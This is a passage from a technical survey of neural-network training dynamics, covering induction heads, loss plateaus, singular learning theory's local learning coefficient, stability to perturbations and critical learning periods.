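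The network learns $\sigma$, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. This replaces the previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. The result shows that easy access to the previous token makes the jump happen earlier, though mechanisms other than induction might also use that access.

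Olsson and colleagues also deleted heads from trained models. In small models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared without the induction heads. The evidence is weaker for small models with feed-forward networks, because deleting a head also disrupts whatever those networks compute from its output. They did not delete heads from their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. In those models, they found that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved, though they had as few as 15 checkpoints to judge from. They also found heads that copied random sequences and did more abstract matching, such as finding the corresponding word in another language. The evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning is therefore causal for small attention-only models and correlational for large ones.

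### The parts of an induction circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, asked why the jump is so abrupt. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence contains two labeled characters, then a third from the same class as one of them. The network has to give the third character's label. Labels are assigned at random in each sequence, so the network can find the answer only in the context.

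Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent for a long time. Guessing among all five labels would give 20 per cent, so the network had learned to choose one of the two labels in its input, but not how to tell which was correct. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99 per cent.

Singh and colleagues held some of the network's activations at ideal values throughout training, an intervention they call clamping, and observed how quickly the rest learned. They did this because checkpoints alone would show only which changes happened at the same time. Clamping let them divide the circuit into three parts: the previous-token step, the matching of query to key, and the copying of the label to the output.

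| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | all three parts | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| previous-token step | matching and copying | plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| copying | previous-token step and matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| previous-token step and copying | matching | close to a smooth exponential |
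| previous-token step and matching | copying | smooth exponential |

The plateau occurs because each of the three parts is of little use until the other two work. The model learns any one part smoothly if the others are already in place, and no single part has to form first. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that multiplies three learned vectors. Its loss plateaus near a saddle point, but the plateau vanishes if two of the vectors start at their final values. The linear network of two matrices has a plateau for the same reason.

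The division into parts also explains why different changes to the data delay the jump. More classes of character slowed the matching but not the copying, and more labels did the reverse. Either change delayed the jump in the full network, so the loss curve alone could not have shown which part was responsible.

The trained network had several induction heads that did much the same job. Deleting the strongest reduced accuracy to about 98 per cent, and deleting any one of the others made almost no difference. But the strongest head also achieved about 98 per cent on its own, and some of the others did well alone too. A small effect from deleting one head therefore does not show that the head is useless.

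### In-context learning that fades

A structure that appears suddenly does not always last. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) changed the task so that each of 12,800 character classes always had the same label. The network could read the label from the context or memorize it during training. Both methods answer every training question correctly, so training accuracy cannot show which one the network uses.

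An experiment tested which strategy the network used by swapping the two labels in the context. A network that uses the context then gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the label from training. Early in training, the network used the context. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and by the end the network relied on memory.

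The final strategy still used the context to narrow the choice of labels. The network was 98.7 per cent accurate when the right label appeared in the context, even next to the wrong character, but did little better than chance when that label was absent. It had learned which label belongs to each class and used this to choose among the labels present.

Most of the induction circuit remained after the change. The second-layer heads kept copying labels to the output, while the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. Singh and colleagues tested this by combining weights from different checkpoints. Networks that combined the final second layer with the first layer from an earlier checkpoint behaved like that earlier checkpoint, provided the circuit had already formed by then. Freezing the first layer at one point in training also kept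 the behaviour from changing.

They conclude that the two strategies compete but also help each other, because both need the same second-layer heads. In this set-up, in-context learning emerged only because the slower strategy was developing at the same time. In-context learning lasted if the character in the context was the identical image to the one in the question, which removed the memory strategy's advantage. A run in which in-context learning disappears does not fit a scheme where the network finds a structure and then refines it, because the structure was a temporary stage on the way to another one.

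### Learning facts about invented people

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied a plateau in a task closer to ordinary language. They invented people, each with a name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. They then trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on short biographies of these people, assembled from template sentences. The test biographies paired people with templates they had not appeared with in training, so memorizing exact sentences was not enough.

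The loss covered only the attributes. A model can learn which values are possible without learning anything about individuals. If there are 100 equally likely degree subjects, for example, the lowest loss it can reach on that attribute this way is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. To go lower, it has to learn about particular people.

Training had three phases. The loss quickly fell to this no-knowledge level, stayed there for a long time, and then fell further as the model learned who had which attributes. The same pattern appeared across learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and in a network that used recurrence instead of attention.

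The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. Doubling the population halves how often each person appears in training, so the model may need several exposures to the same people before it can detect that attributes belong to individuals. Zucchet and colleagues also suspected a problem inside the network. For the model to learn a person's birthplace, the error at the birthplace has to travel back through attention to the part of the network that processes the name. While the model attends mainly to other words, most of the error goes to the parts that process those words.

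In one experiment, researchers trained a reference model and saved its checkpoints. They then restarted training from the same initial weights, but replaced the new model's attention maps with those that one checkpoint produced on the same text. The new model had no plateau when the maps came from after the reference model's plateau. Maps from later in the plateau were generally better than earlier ones, so the reference model's attention improved while its loss was flat.

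Maps from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, so the improvement was not steady. The model was then learning which values go with each kind of attribute, so it attended to words such as "degree" and neglected the name. The quickest early progress therefore made the next phase harder to reach.

This experiment also connects the two explanations. The replacement maps removed the plateau even though each person appeared no more often than before. Rare encounters therefore do not cause a plateau directly, and more likely lengthen it by slowing the formation of the attention circuit. Measured attention to the name also grew during the plateau, which fits this account, but Zucchet and colleagues call this evidence purely correlational.

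If the circuit works for everyone once it has formed, training more often on a few people should shorten the plateau. To test this, the researchers made the frequency of the $i$-th person proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so that $\alpha = 0$ makes everyone equally common. The plateau was shortest for $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the first person appears about 5 times as often as the tenth and 126 times as often as the thousandth. Higher values of $\alpha$ lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people.

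Uneven data also has a drawback after the plateau, since the model learns little about people who rarely appear in it. Zucchet and colleagues avoided this by training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards. With 128,000 people, this schedule gave an accuracy of about 95 per cent. Another model, trained on only 83,000 people throughout, learned nearly all of them, but that is only 63 per cent of the full population. The gain therefore came from the order of the data and not merely from having fewer people to learn.

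As soon as the plateau ended and the model learned facts about the people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. Before that, its predictions for such people had followed the overall frequencies.

Zucchet and colleagues speculate that individual tasks within natural text have similar plateaus. Biderman and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kangaslahti and co-authors that fits this idea. Splitting the loss by type of example revealed abrupt gains in particular skills that the smooth overall loss had hidden. That result supports the idea that the jumps exist, but it does not show that attention circuits cause them.

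### Counting characters in a line

In the remaining case, the network has to keep track of a quantity. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, it needs a count of the characters since the last break. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that the trained language model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count as a position along a curve in its activations. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar curve, shaped roughly like a helix, in Llama-3.1-8B.

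Both studies describe fully trained models. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, ICML 2026 workshop) tracks how such a structure forms in a small transformer during training on synthetic text. The network's accuracy at predicting line breaks jumped at the same time as a one-dimensional curve appeared, with the counts arranged in order along it.

Chaudhari then deleted, at different points in training, the directions that encode the count. This had no effect early on, but it damaged the predictions more and more as the curve took shape. The network therefore came to depend on the structure gradually, although its predictions improved abruptly.

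The weights behaved as one would expect near a saddle point. Updates to the attention weights were concentrated in a few directions, and the loss landscape temporarily curved downward in at least one direction. Smaller starting weights also slowed the transition, as they do in the linear networks. These results support the saddle explanation, but changing the starting weights affects the whole network, so the slower transition cannot show that the counting structure in particular sets the timing.

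### Use and timing

These experiments intervene in two ways. Deleting a structure from a saved checkpoint shows whether the network uses it at that point, while supplying, strengthening or weakening it during training shows whether it affects when the jump happens. Deletion may not reveal what delays the jump, because a network could depend completely on a structure that forms quickly once some other obstacle is gone.

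| Study | What forms | When | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalani and Hu | attention to the relevant inputs | begins during the plateau | changed during training; plateau shortened, lengthened or removed |
| Olsson and colleagues | induction heads | together with the jump | easier to form in a changed architecture, which advanced the jump; deleted only in small models |
| Singh and colleagues, 2024 | three parts of an induction circuit | each learns smoothly when the others are supplied | supplied during training; plateau shortened or removed |
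| Zucchet and colleagues | attention to names | grows during the plateau | supplied during training; plateau removed |
| Chaudhari | ordered curve of character counts | together with the jump | deleted from checkpoints; predictions got worse |

Gopalani and Hu, and Zucchet and colleagues, have the most complete evidence, because they show that the model makes progress before the jump and they can control when the jump happens. However, they removed the plateau by supplying attention from a run that had already solved the task. This shows that good attention is enough to avoid the plateau in their tasks, but not that every run has to learn it in the same order.

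These measurements would be difficult to extend to a language model. Gopalani and Hu could calculate attention progress only because they knew which inputs each answer needs, and nobody knows this for most of what a language model does. The method of Zucchet and colleagues doesn't depend on this knowledge. It tests how useful a checkpoint's attention is by training another model with it, so each measurement requires a new training run.

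## Measuring model complexity to find stages

To find stages in a large model's training, researchers need a measurement that doesn't require knowing the task in advance. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, suggests measuring how far the weights can move without increasing the loss. If this range shrinks or grows at certain times in a run, those times are candidates for phase boundaries.

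### Room around a solution

Many weight settings can compute the same function. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. If the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. In the theory, models with this kind of freedom are called "singular".

The theory measures the freedom by volume. Take a setting $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss and collect all nearby settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the volume of this set shrinks with $\epsilon$ as

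$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Halving $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, which is 4 for $\lambda = 2$ and 1,024 for $\lambda = 10$. A solution with a higher coefficient therefore has to be specified more precisely, which is the sense in which $\lambda$ measures complexity.

| Loss near the minimum | Shape of the low-loss set | $\lambda$ |
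|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | a small disc | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | a strip, because $w_2$ has no effect | 1/2 |
| $(w_1 + w_2)^2$ | a diagonal strip, because opposite changes cancel | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^4$ | an oval, longer in the direction of $w_2$ | 3/4 |

Every direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to the coefficient, so $d$ fully constrained weights give $d/2$. Steepness does not affect the coefficient, so a loss of $100\,w_1^2$ has the same one as $w_1^2$. The factor of 100 changes only the constant $c$.

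### How more data favours complex solutions

Bayesian inference does not settle on one set of weights. It gives every setting a probability proportional to a prior weight times $e^{-nL(w)}$, where $n$ is the number of independent examples. To find the total probability of a region around $w^*$, notice that $e^{-nL(w)}$ becomes small once the loss is more than about $1/n$ above the minimum. The settings that matter fill a volume of about $(1/n)^\lambda$, so the total is roughly $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. Minus the logarithm of this is the region's free energy,

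$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

and the region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. The cost of a poor fit grows in proportion to $n$, while the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm.

Suppose a simple region has a loss 0.01 above the best possible and a coefficient of 2, and an exact region has the best possible loss and a coefficient of 10. Leaving out the loss they share, their free energies are:

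| Examples $n$ | Simple region, $0.01n + 2\ln n$ | Exact region, $10\ln n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.8 | 69.1 |
| 7,100 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| 20,000 | 219.8 | 99.0 |

The exact region becomes more probable than the simple one once $0.01n$ exceeds $8 \ln n$, at about 7,100 examples. The switch is sharp because free energies are logarithms of probabilities. At 6,600 examples the simple region is about 80 times as probable as the exact one, and at 7,600 the exact one is about 90 times as probable. But the formula leaves out constants, such as the prior weight of each region. If these favoured the simple region by 10, the switch would come about 1,100 examples later.

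This result describes Bayesian inference as the number of samples grows, which is different from training for more steps. A run that goes over the same 1,000 examples for a million steps has $n = 1{,}000$ throughout. SGD also follows a single path instead of comparing all regions at once, so it can stay in a region that is no longer the most probable under the Bayesian calculation. Applying the formula to a training run is therefore an analogy, and whether it holds has to be tested empirically.

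### Polygons in a toy model

Chen and colleagues tested both sides of the analogy in their toy network, which squeezes six input features into two dimensions and is small enough for exact calculation. Its output is

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Only one feature is non-zero at a time. Each column of $W$ is a vector in the plane that represents one feature, and the gradient is zero when these vectors form certain regular polygons. The network represents all six features in the hexagon but only five in the pentagon.

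Each coefficient $\lambda$ here is half the number of constrained directions. The network has 18 adjustable numbers, 12 in $W$ and 6 in $b$. Rotating the whole hexagon has no effect, so 17 directions are constrained and $\lambda$ is 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary a little without effect, which frees three more directions and gives 7. A variant of the pentagon always outputs 1/12 for the missing feature, its average value in the data, which constrains those three directions again.

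| Arrangement | $\lambda$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| pentagon with a constant guess | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

During training, the loss paused at values matching such arrangements. In one observed path, the model moved from four arrows to the pentagon and then to the pentagon with the constant guess. The estimated coefficient rose whenever the loss dropped. Chen and colleagues started these runs close to an arrangement of four arrows to make the early pauses easier to see, so the runs do not show how common such pauses are from an ordinary random start.

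The free energy formula predicted that the Bayesian switch from pentagon to hexagon would occur at about 600 examples, close to where it occurred when Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution. SGD did not make that switch in their runs, so they propose a weaker link, in which every transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two arrangements. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they observed and is inconclusive for two. Even if they are right, the theory would predict where a run may pause and that complexity should rise from one pause to the next, but not the step at which the run moves on.

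### Estimating the coefficient in a transformer

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a transformer. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated it with a method that Lau and co-authors had developed. Starting from a checkpoint $w^*$, the method lets the weights wander by noisy gradient steps while a pull of strength $\gamma$ holds them near the start. The estimate is

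$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\langle L(w)\rangle - L(w^*)\big)$$

where the angle brackets are an average over the wandering and $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours low loss. The more directions in which the loss rises, the more the wandering costs and the higher the estimate. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 of these walks from each checkpoint, 200 steps each. All the checkpoints together took around 200 hours on one graphics processor.

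The definition of $\lambda$ requires a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. The random walk used to estimate $\lambda$ can then move to a lower loss and produce a negative estimate. A strong enough pull toward the walk's starting point prevented this and gave stable values throughout training, but it is an open problem why these values should be meaningful away from a minimum.

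The pull also makes the estimate depend on steepness, which the exact coefficient ignores. A formula in Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, shows by how much. If the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu + \gamma}$$

For the language model, $n\beta$ was 21.7 and $\gamma$ was 100. At these settings, if the walk samples perfectly, a direction with curvature 46 adds 0.45 to the estimate, one with curvature 4.6 adds 0.25 and one with curvature 0.46 adds 0.05. A rise in the estimate can therefore mean that more directions have become constrained, or only that already constrained directions have become steeper.

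### The stages of two small models

The language model had about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention without feed-forward networks, and it trained on ordinary text. The second model had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from context. Each of its sequences had its own hidden vector $t$ and showed pairs $(x, y)$ in which $y$ was $t \cdot x$ plus noise. The model had to predict $y$ for a new $x$.

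Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve of estimates and placed a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of the training step was close to zero. Each stage is therefore a period in which the coefficient changes, and the boundaries mark where it briefly stops changing. Their positions depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for treating a slope as zero. They also depend on the use of a logarithmic time axis, although a point where the coefficient turns from rising to falling is the same on any time axis.

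| Model | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0 to 900 | predicts each token from the one before it (bigrams) |
| Language | 900 to 6,500 | learns common sequences of three or four tokens (n-grams); begins to use position |
| Language | 6,500 to 8,500 | previous-token heads form; coefficient falls |
| Language | 8,500 to 17,000 | induction heads form; in-context learning improves |
| Language | after 17,000 | no major change found |
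| Regression | 0 to 1,000 | learns the best answer that ignores the context, which is zero |
| Regression | 1,000 to 40,000 | learns to use the context |
| Regression | 40,000 to 320,000 (two stages) | specialises in typical inputs; coefficient falls |
| Regression | after 320,000 | no major change found |

Because the regression model specialised, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on ones with unusually large inputs. The language model learned the simplest statistics first and longer patterns later, and larger models learn in a similar order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that their predictions first follow the frequencies of single items and later those of five-item sequences.

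Across five seeds for each model, the first four stages of the language model and all five stages of the regression model appeared in every run. The language model's last stage split in two in three of its five runs, and the estimates were also noisiest there. For the language model, the coefficient also added information beyond the loss, whereas two of the regression boundaries were clear from the loss alone. Two standard measures of curvature, the sum of the eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix and the largest eigenvalue, missed three of the four regression boundaries. Both measures depend mostly on the steepest directions, while the coefficient depends on how many directions are constrained.

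The descriptions of the stages rest on weaker evidence than the boundaries do. Hoogland and colleagues placed the boundaries first, then searched for measurements that changed in each stage, and a long enough search will find some. Induction heads are the best confirmation because Olsson and colleagues had already tied them to an abrupt change in other models. The main changes in the last stage of both models are unknown, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which uses the same five stages for its language model, still lists those in the fifth as undetermined.

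The falling coefficients are a puzzle for the theory. In the transitions the free energy formula was meant to explain, complexity rises as the loss falls, and solutions also become more complex in the saddle-to-saddle account of linear networks. A fall in $\lambda$ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but no full account of these stages exists. In the regression model, many weights in the last normalisation layer went to zero, so its output stopped depending on many other weights. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. This process resembles the clean-up phase in grokking, when weight decay removes the memorised solution.

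A later version of the paper replaces "Drives" in the title with "and", and describes the evidence as suggestive and the stages as approximate. The new title no longer implies causation. The study never changed the geometry of the loss to see whether development changed with it, and even the earlier version left establishing a causal connection to future work.

*Patterning* (2026) has since used the same theory to intervene in training. It uses susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to small changes in the mix of training data. Re-weighting the data in a direction chosen from these measurements made the induction circuit of a small language model form earlier or later, so the measurements help identify which data build the circuit. This does not show that geometry is the cause, because the intervention changes the data directly and the geometry only as a consequence.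 The reasoning behind the intervention also assumes that SGD finds the solutions that Bayesian inference favours, which can fail, as it did with the pentagon and hexagon.

### Single attention heads

Measuring the coefficient of the whole model shows that something changed but not where. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimates the coefficient for one attention head at a time by varying only that head's weights, in the same kind of two-layer language model.

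The heads had similar curves early in training, which later diverged. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape alone put heads of the same kind together: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and "multigram" heads. A multigram is a common set of three or four tokens in a fixed order, possibly with gaps between them. Among the second-layer heads, those that had memorised more multigrams tended to have higher coefficients, while heads that follow a short rule, such as induction, had lower ones. This fits the interpretation of $\lambda$ as complexity, since a list takes longer to write down than a rule. The multigram group is less well defined than the others because it includes every head that did not fit another description.

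Researchers can also measure the loss on different kinds of text while keeping the head fixed. The two induction heads ended with nearly equal coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. To test this, they deleted each head and examined which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these involved more punctuation and special characters. This is a better test than matching a curve to known events, because the deletions could have contradicted what the coefficient suggested. Wang and colleagues caution that the estimates are more trustworthy for ranking heads than as absolute values.

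### Few stages or many components

One objection, raised on the online forum LessWrong, is that these phases are only roughly discrete and are better explained by many components being learned at different times. If each head or circuit develops on its own schedule, the whole model's coefficient will level off whenever few of them are changing, and this plateau will look like a boundary even though no single switch took place. Such plateaus are easy to see in a model with only a few heads, but they could disappear in one with thousands of components, just as a linear network's jumps merge when its patterns have similar strengths.

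Hoogland and colleagues accept much of this. They expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to appear as separate stages in the coefficient, and they expect changes in larger models to be more gradual. They still think these changes will be separated by brief pauses, during which the network stays near one solution.

Their own measurements partly support the objection. The first-layer heads of the induction circuit strengthened their attention to the previous token throughout the third and fourth stages, so the boundary between these stages falls in the middle of a single process. The heads had already begun to pass information to each other in the second stage, before their attention patterns showed it. Wang and colleagues found that the two induction heads acquired in-context learning at different times, and that heads of the same type pause together, while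 the curves of different types diverge. Repeatability across seeds does not settle the question, because components would also develop in the same order every time if the data determined their schedules. It does show that the schedule is regular enough for the stages to be a useful description of these small models. A boundary in the coefficient is therefore best understood as a gap between developments, not necessarily a change of state in the whole network.

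### Larger models

Work from 2026 has applied these methods to much larger networks. Ji and colleagues cite applications to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores the outputs of other models. They point out that these studies had no independently identified circuit to check the geometry against.

Researchers studied how Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters and 154 saved checkpoints, closes nested brackets, a task that a simple known algorithm can do correctly. They identified a five-step circuit using interventions alone, then measured the geometry of all 144 of the model's components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward networks) at every checkpoint.

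The usual way of estimating the coefficient failed at this size. With a standard pull, the walk moved each weight by several times its magnitude, so the estimate described a model that no longer made the same predictions. With a pull strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull. Ji and colleagues therefore drew weights only from a region where the predictions stayed the same.

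Inside that region, the geometric measurements partly agreed with the interventions. The change in a component's total curvature between neighbouring checkpoints had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with the change in the effect of removing that component. Most of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole model, which gives little information about when a particular circuit forms. An estimate closer to a count of constrained directions was more specific to each component. It followed changes in the components' effects across the model as a whole but did not track the growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

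There may also have been no abrupt change to find, because Pythia-1B learns to match brackets only gradually and partially, reaching about 60 per cent accuracy on closing brackets. In the models where the coefficient has matched abrupt changes, researchers made the match after training was over. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition.

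## Disturbing a run to find when its outcome is settled

Complexity estimates and loss curves describe a network's state at a given moment, but they don't show whether that moment matters for the finished network. To find out, researchers change something partway through a run, let training continue, and compare the result with an undisturbed run. They then repeat the experiment with the same change made at a later step. If the change has lasting effects only when made early, the early and later parts of training differ in how they affect the finished network, not just in measurements such as loss.

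Researchers have changed the weights, the order of the training examples and the examples themselves. Runs become insensitive to these three kinds of change at very different times, so a run's outcome is not settled all at once.

### Tiny changes to the weights

Zhou and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights on the same sequence of minibatches. At step $t_0$ they slightly changed the weights of one copy, and at a later step $t_1$ they compared the two. They give the size of the change as $10^{-7}$, but it is unclear from their notation how they measured it. They used two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

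One comparison was the disagreement rate, the share of test images to which the copies give different labels. Another was the loss barrier. If the copies have weights $w$ and $w'$, the barrier is

$$B = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} L\big(\alpha w + (1-\alpha) w'\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(w) + L(w')\big)$$

The barrier is how far the loss rises on a straight line between the copies. For example, the loss $(w^2-1)^2$ is zero at $w = 1$ and $w = -1$ but equals 1 halfway between them, so the barrier is 1. A barrier near zero suggests that both copies lie in the same basin, or valley, of the loss.

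For VGG-16, a large barrier appeared only if the change came before about iteration 2,500 and the comparison after that point. The disagreement rate followed a similar pattern. For ResNet-20, the turning point was between iterations 100 and 500. Zhou and colleagues call this early sensitivity the "chaos effect".

The neural tangent kernel also changed rapidly before the turning point, and kept changing afterwards, but within limits. Zhou and colleagues took the kernels at iterations 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 and measured the angle between each one and later kernels. The angle grew at first and then stayed nearly constant, as if the kernel were moving inside a narrow cone, which they call the "cone effect".

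The movement inside the cone is useful. When Zhou and colleagues switched to a linearised form of training, which holds the kernel fixed, test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched, especially after iteration 2,000. The later part of the run is therefore not lazy training, even though small changes made then affect the outcome less. The evidence comes from a preprint, also presented as a workshop poster, and covers only small image classifiers.

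In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the change as well as its timing. In a ResNet-20 at the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to create a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect when made 0.5 per cent of the way through the run. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the starting weights to create any barrier. Stability therefore kept increasing throughout training. An experiment with changes of one fixed size can find a turning point, but one with larger changes would find it later in training.

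Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, and that alone would produce a barrier. Kwok and colleagues tried to reorder the neurons of one copy to match the other, but this did not lower the barriers. The copies' internal representations also differed. Both results suggest that the early changes led to different functions.

The word "chaos" is used loosely here. Small differences grow exponentially in a chaotic system, but Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially. Some language models also became easier to disturb during fine-tuning after longer pretraining, so more training does not always bring more stability.

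### Copies that see the data in a different order

The random order of the data already disturbs ordinary training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for $k$ steps, copied it, and finished training both copies with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They then measured the error rate along the straight line between the finished copies' weights. If it stayed less than 2 percentage points above the copies' average, they counted the copies as linearly mode connected, meaning that both ended in the same basin.

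This definition covers only linear paths. Earlier researchers had found curved paths of constant loss between networks trained from different starting weights, so two networks with a barrier on the linear path between them may still belong to one connected region.

When the copies separated at step 0, the error between them usually rose to the level of random guessing. Only LeNet, a small network trained on handwritten digits, was stable from the start. The others became stable later, according to their test error:

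| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | iteration 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | iteration 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. On its training images, Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point that Frankle and colleagues tested.

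These settling times conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues. VGG-16 settled before ResNet-20 in the experiment with data orders, but after it in the experiment with tiny weight changes. The VGG-16 result is especially odd, because a new data order disturbs the weights far more than a change of $10^{-7}$, yet the network withstood it sooner. One group measured the loss and the other measured the error rate with a 2-point allowance, and details of training may also have differed. Iteration 2,500 is therefore not a fixed settling point for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

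The boundary does, however, predict whether a sparse version of the network can match the full network's accuracy. Frankle and colleagues removed the smallest weights from a trained network, reset the remaining ones to their values at step $k$, and trained this sparse network again. At the most extreme levels of sparsity they studied, such networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable to the data order. A ResNet-20 with 16.8 per cent of its weights failed to do so when reset to step 0 but succeeded when reset to step 500. Stability also matters when combining networks by averaging their weights, the subject of *Model Merging* (2026), because the averaged network performs badly if a barrier separates the original networks.

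### What a network gains in its first few hundred steps

Something about the weights at iteration 500 makes sparse training possible. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, tried to identify it. They first followed a ResNet-20 through 4,000 iterations, or ten epochs, of training on CIFAR-10 and described three sub-phases:

- In roughly the first ten iterations, the gradients were very large and many weights changed sign.
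- Until about iteration 500, accuracy rose quickly. The gradients shrank to a minimum near iteration 200 and then grew to a stable level.
- After that, the weights and the accuracy kept changing in the same direction but more slowly.

Accuracy was 55 per cent after one epoch and approached 80 per cent by iteration 2,000, compared with 91.5 per cent at the end of the full run.

They then disturbed the weights of sparse networks. Shuffling the weights within each layer, which leaves their overall distribution unchanged, removed the whole advantage of the weights from iteration 500 over the starting weights. The gain therefore came from the arrangement of particular weights. It was also fairly robust to random noise. At iteration 500, the networks tolerated noise of about half to one times the spread of the starting weights. At iteration 2,000, some benefit survived even with noise of twice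 that spread.

Most of this early learning does not require the labels. Frankle and colleagues trained a network to recognise how far each image had been rotated, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for normal training. After 40 epochs of rotation training, the sparse networks trained about as well as they did after 1.25 epochs on the real task, so the labels made this stage about 32 times faster. Training on random labels gave no benefit.

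### Blurred images and critical periods

A kitten with one eye covered early in life can permanently lose vision in that eye, whereas covering the eye later does much less harm. Biologists call the sensitive time a critical period. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for something similar in image classifiers. They blurred CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. Each network trained only on blurred images at first, then on clear ones for 160 epochs, however long the blurred phase had lasted.

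If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher than without blur, up to three times as high. This experiment alone cannot separate the effect of the blur's timing from the effect of its duration, so Achille and colleagues also blurred the images for a fixed 40 epochs at different times. The damage was greatest when the blur came at around epoch 30 and was small or absent when it came late.

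The damage depended on the kind of corruption as well as its timing. Networks recovered fully from a period of upside-down images or permuted labels. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that blurring does more harm because the network adapts to images without fine detail, whereas noise gives it no information about images.

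The critical period lasts far longer than the sensitivity to data order. ResNet-20 became stable to data order after about five epochs, but blurring the images could still do damage several tens of epochs into a run. The networks differed, but a gap is also plausible because reordering the images leaves the loss unchanged, whereas blurring them changes it. A network that has settled in one basin can therefore still leave it when the data change. Researchers may thus mean very different lengths of time by the "early phase". *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) lists estimates for CIFAR images that range from 10–20 epochs in one study to 25–100 in another, depending on what the researchers measured.

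Achille and colleagues connect the critical period with the Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the network's predicted probabilities $p_w(y \mid x)$. They mainly used its total over all weights,

$$\operatorname{tr} F = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y \mid x)} \big\| \nabla_w \ln p_w(y \mid x) \big\|^2$$

where $y$ is a label drawn from the network's own predictions. This quantity rose steeply early in training, then fell once test accuracy began to level off. Achille and colleagues call the fall "consolidation", another meaning for that word. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell at about the same times.

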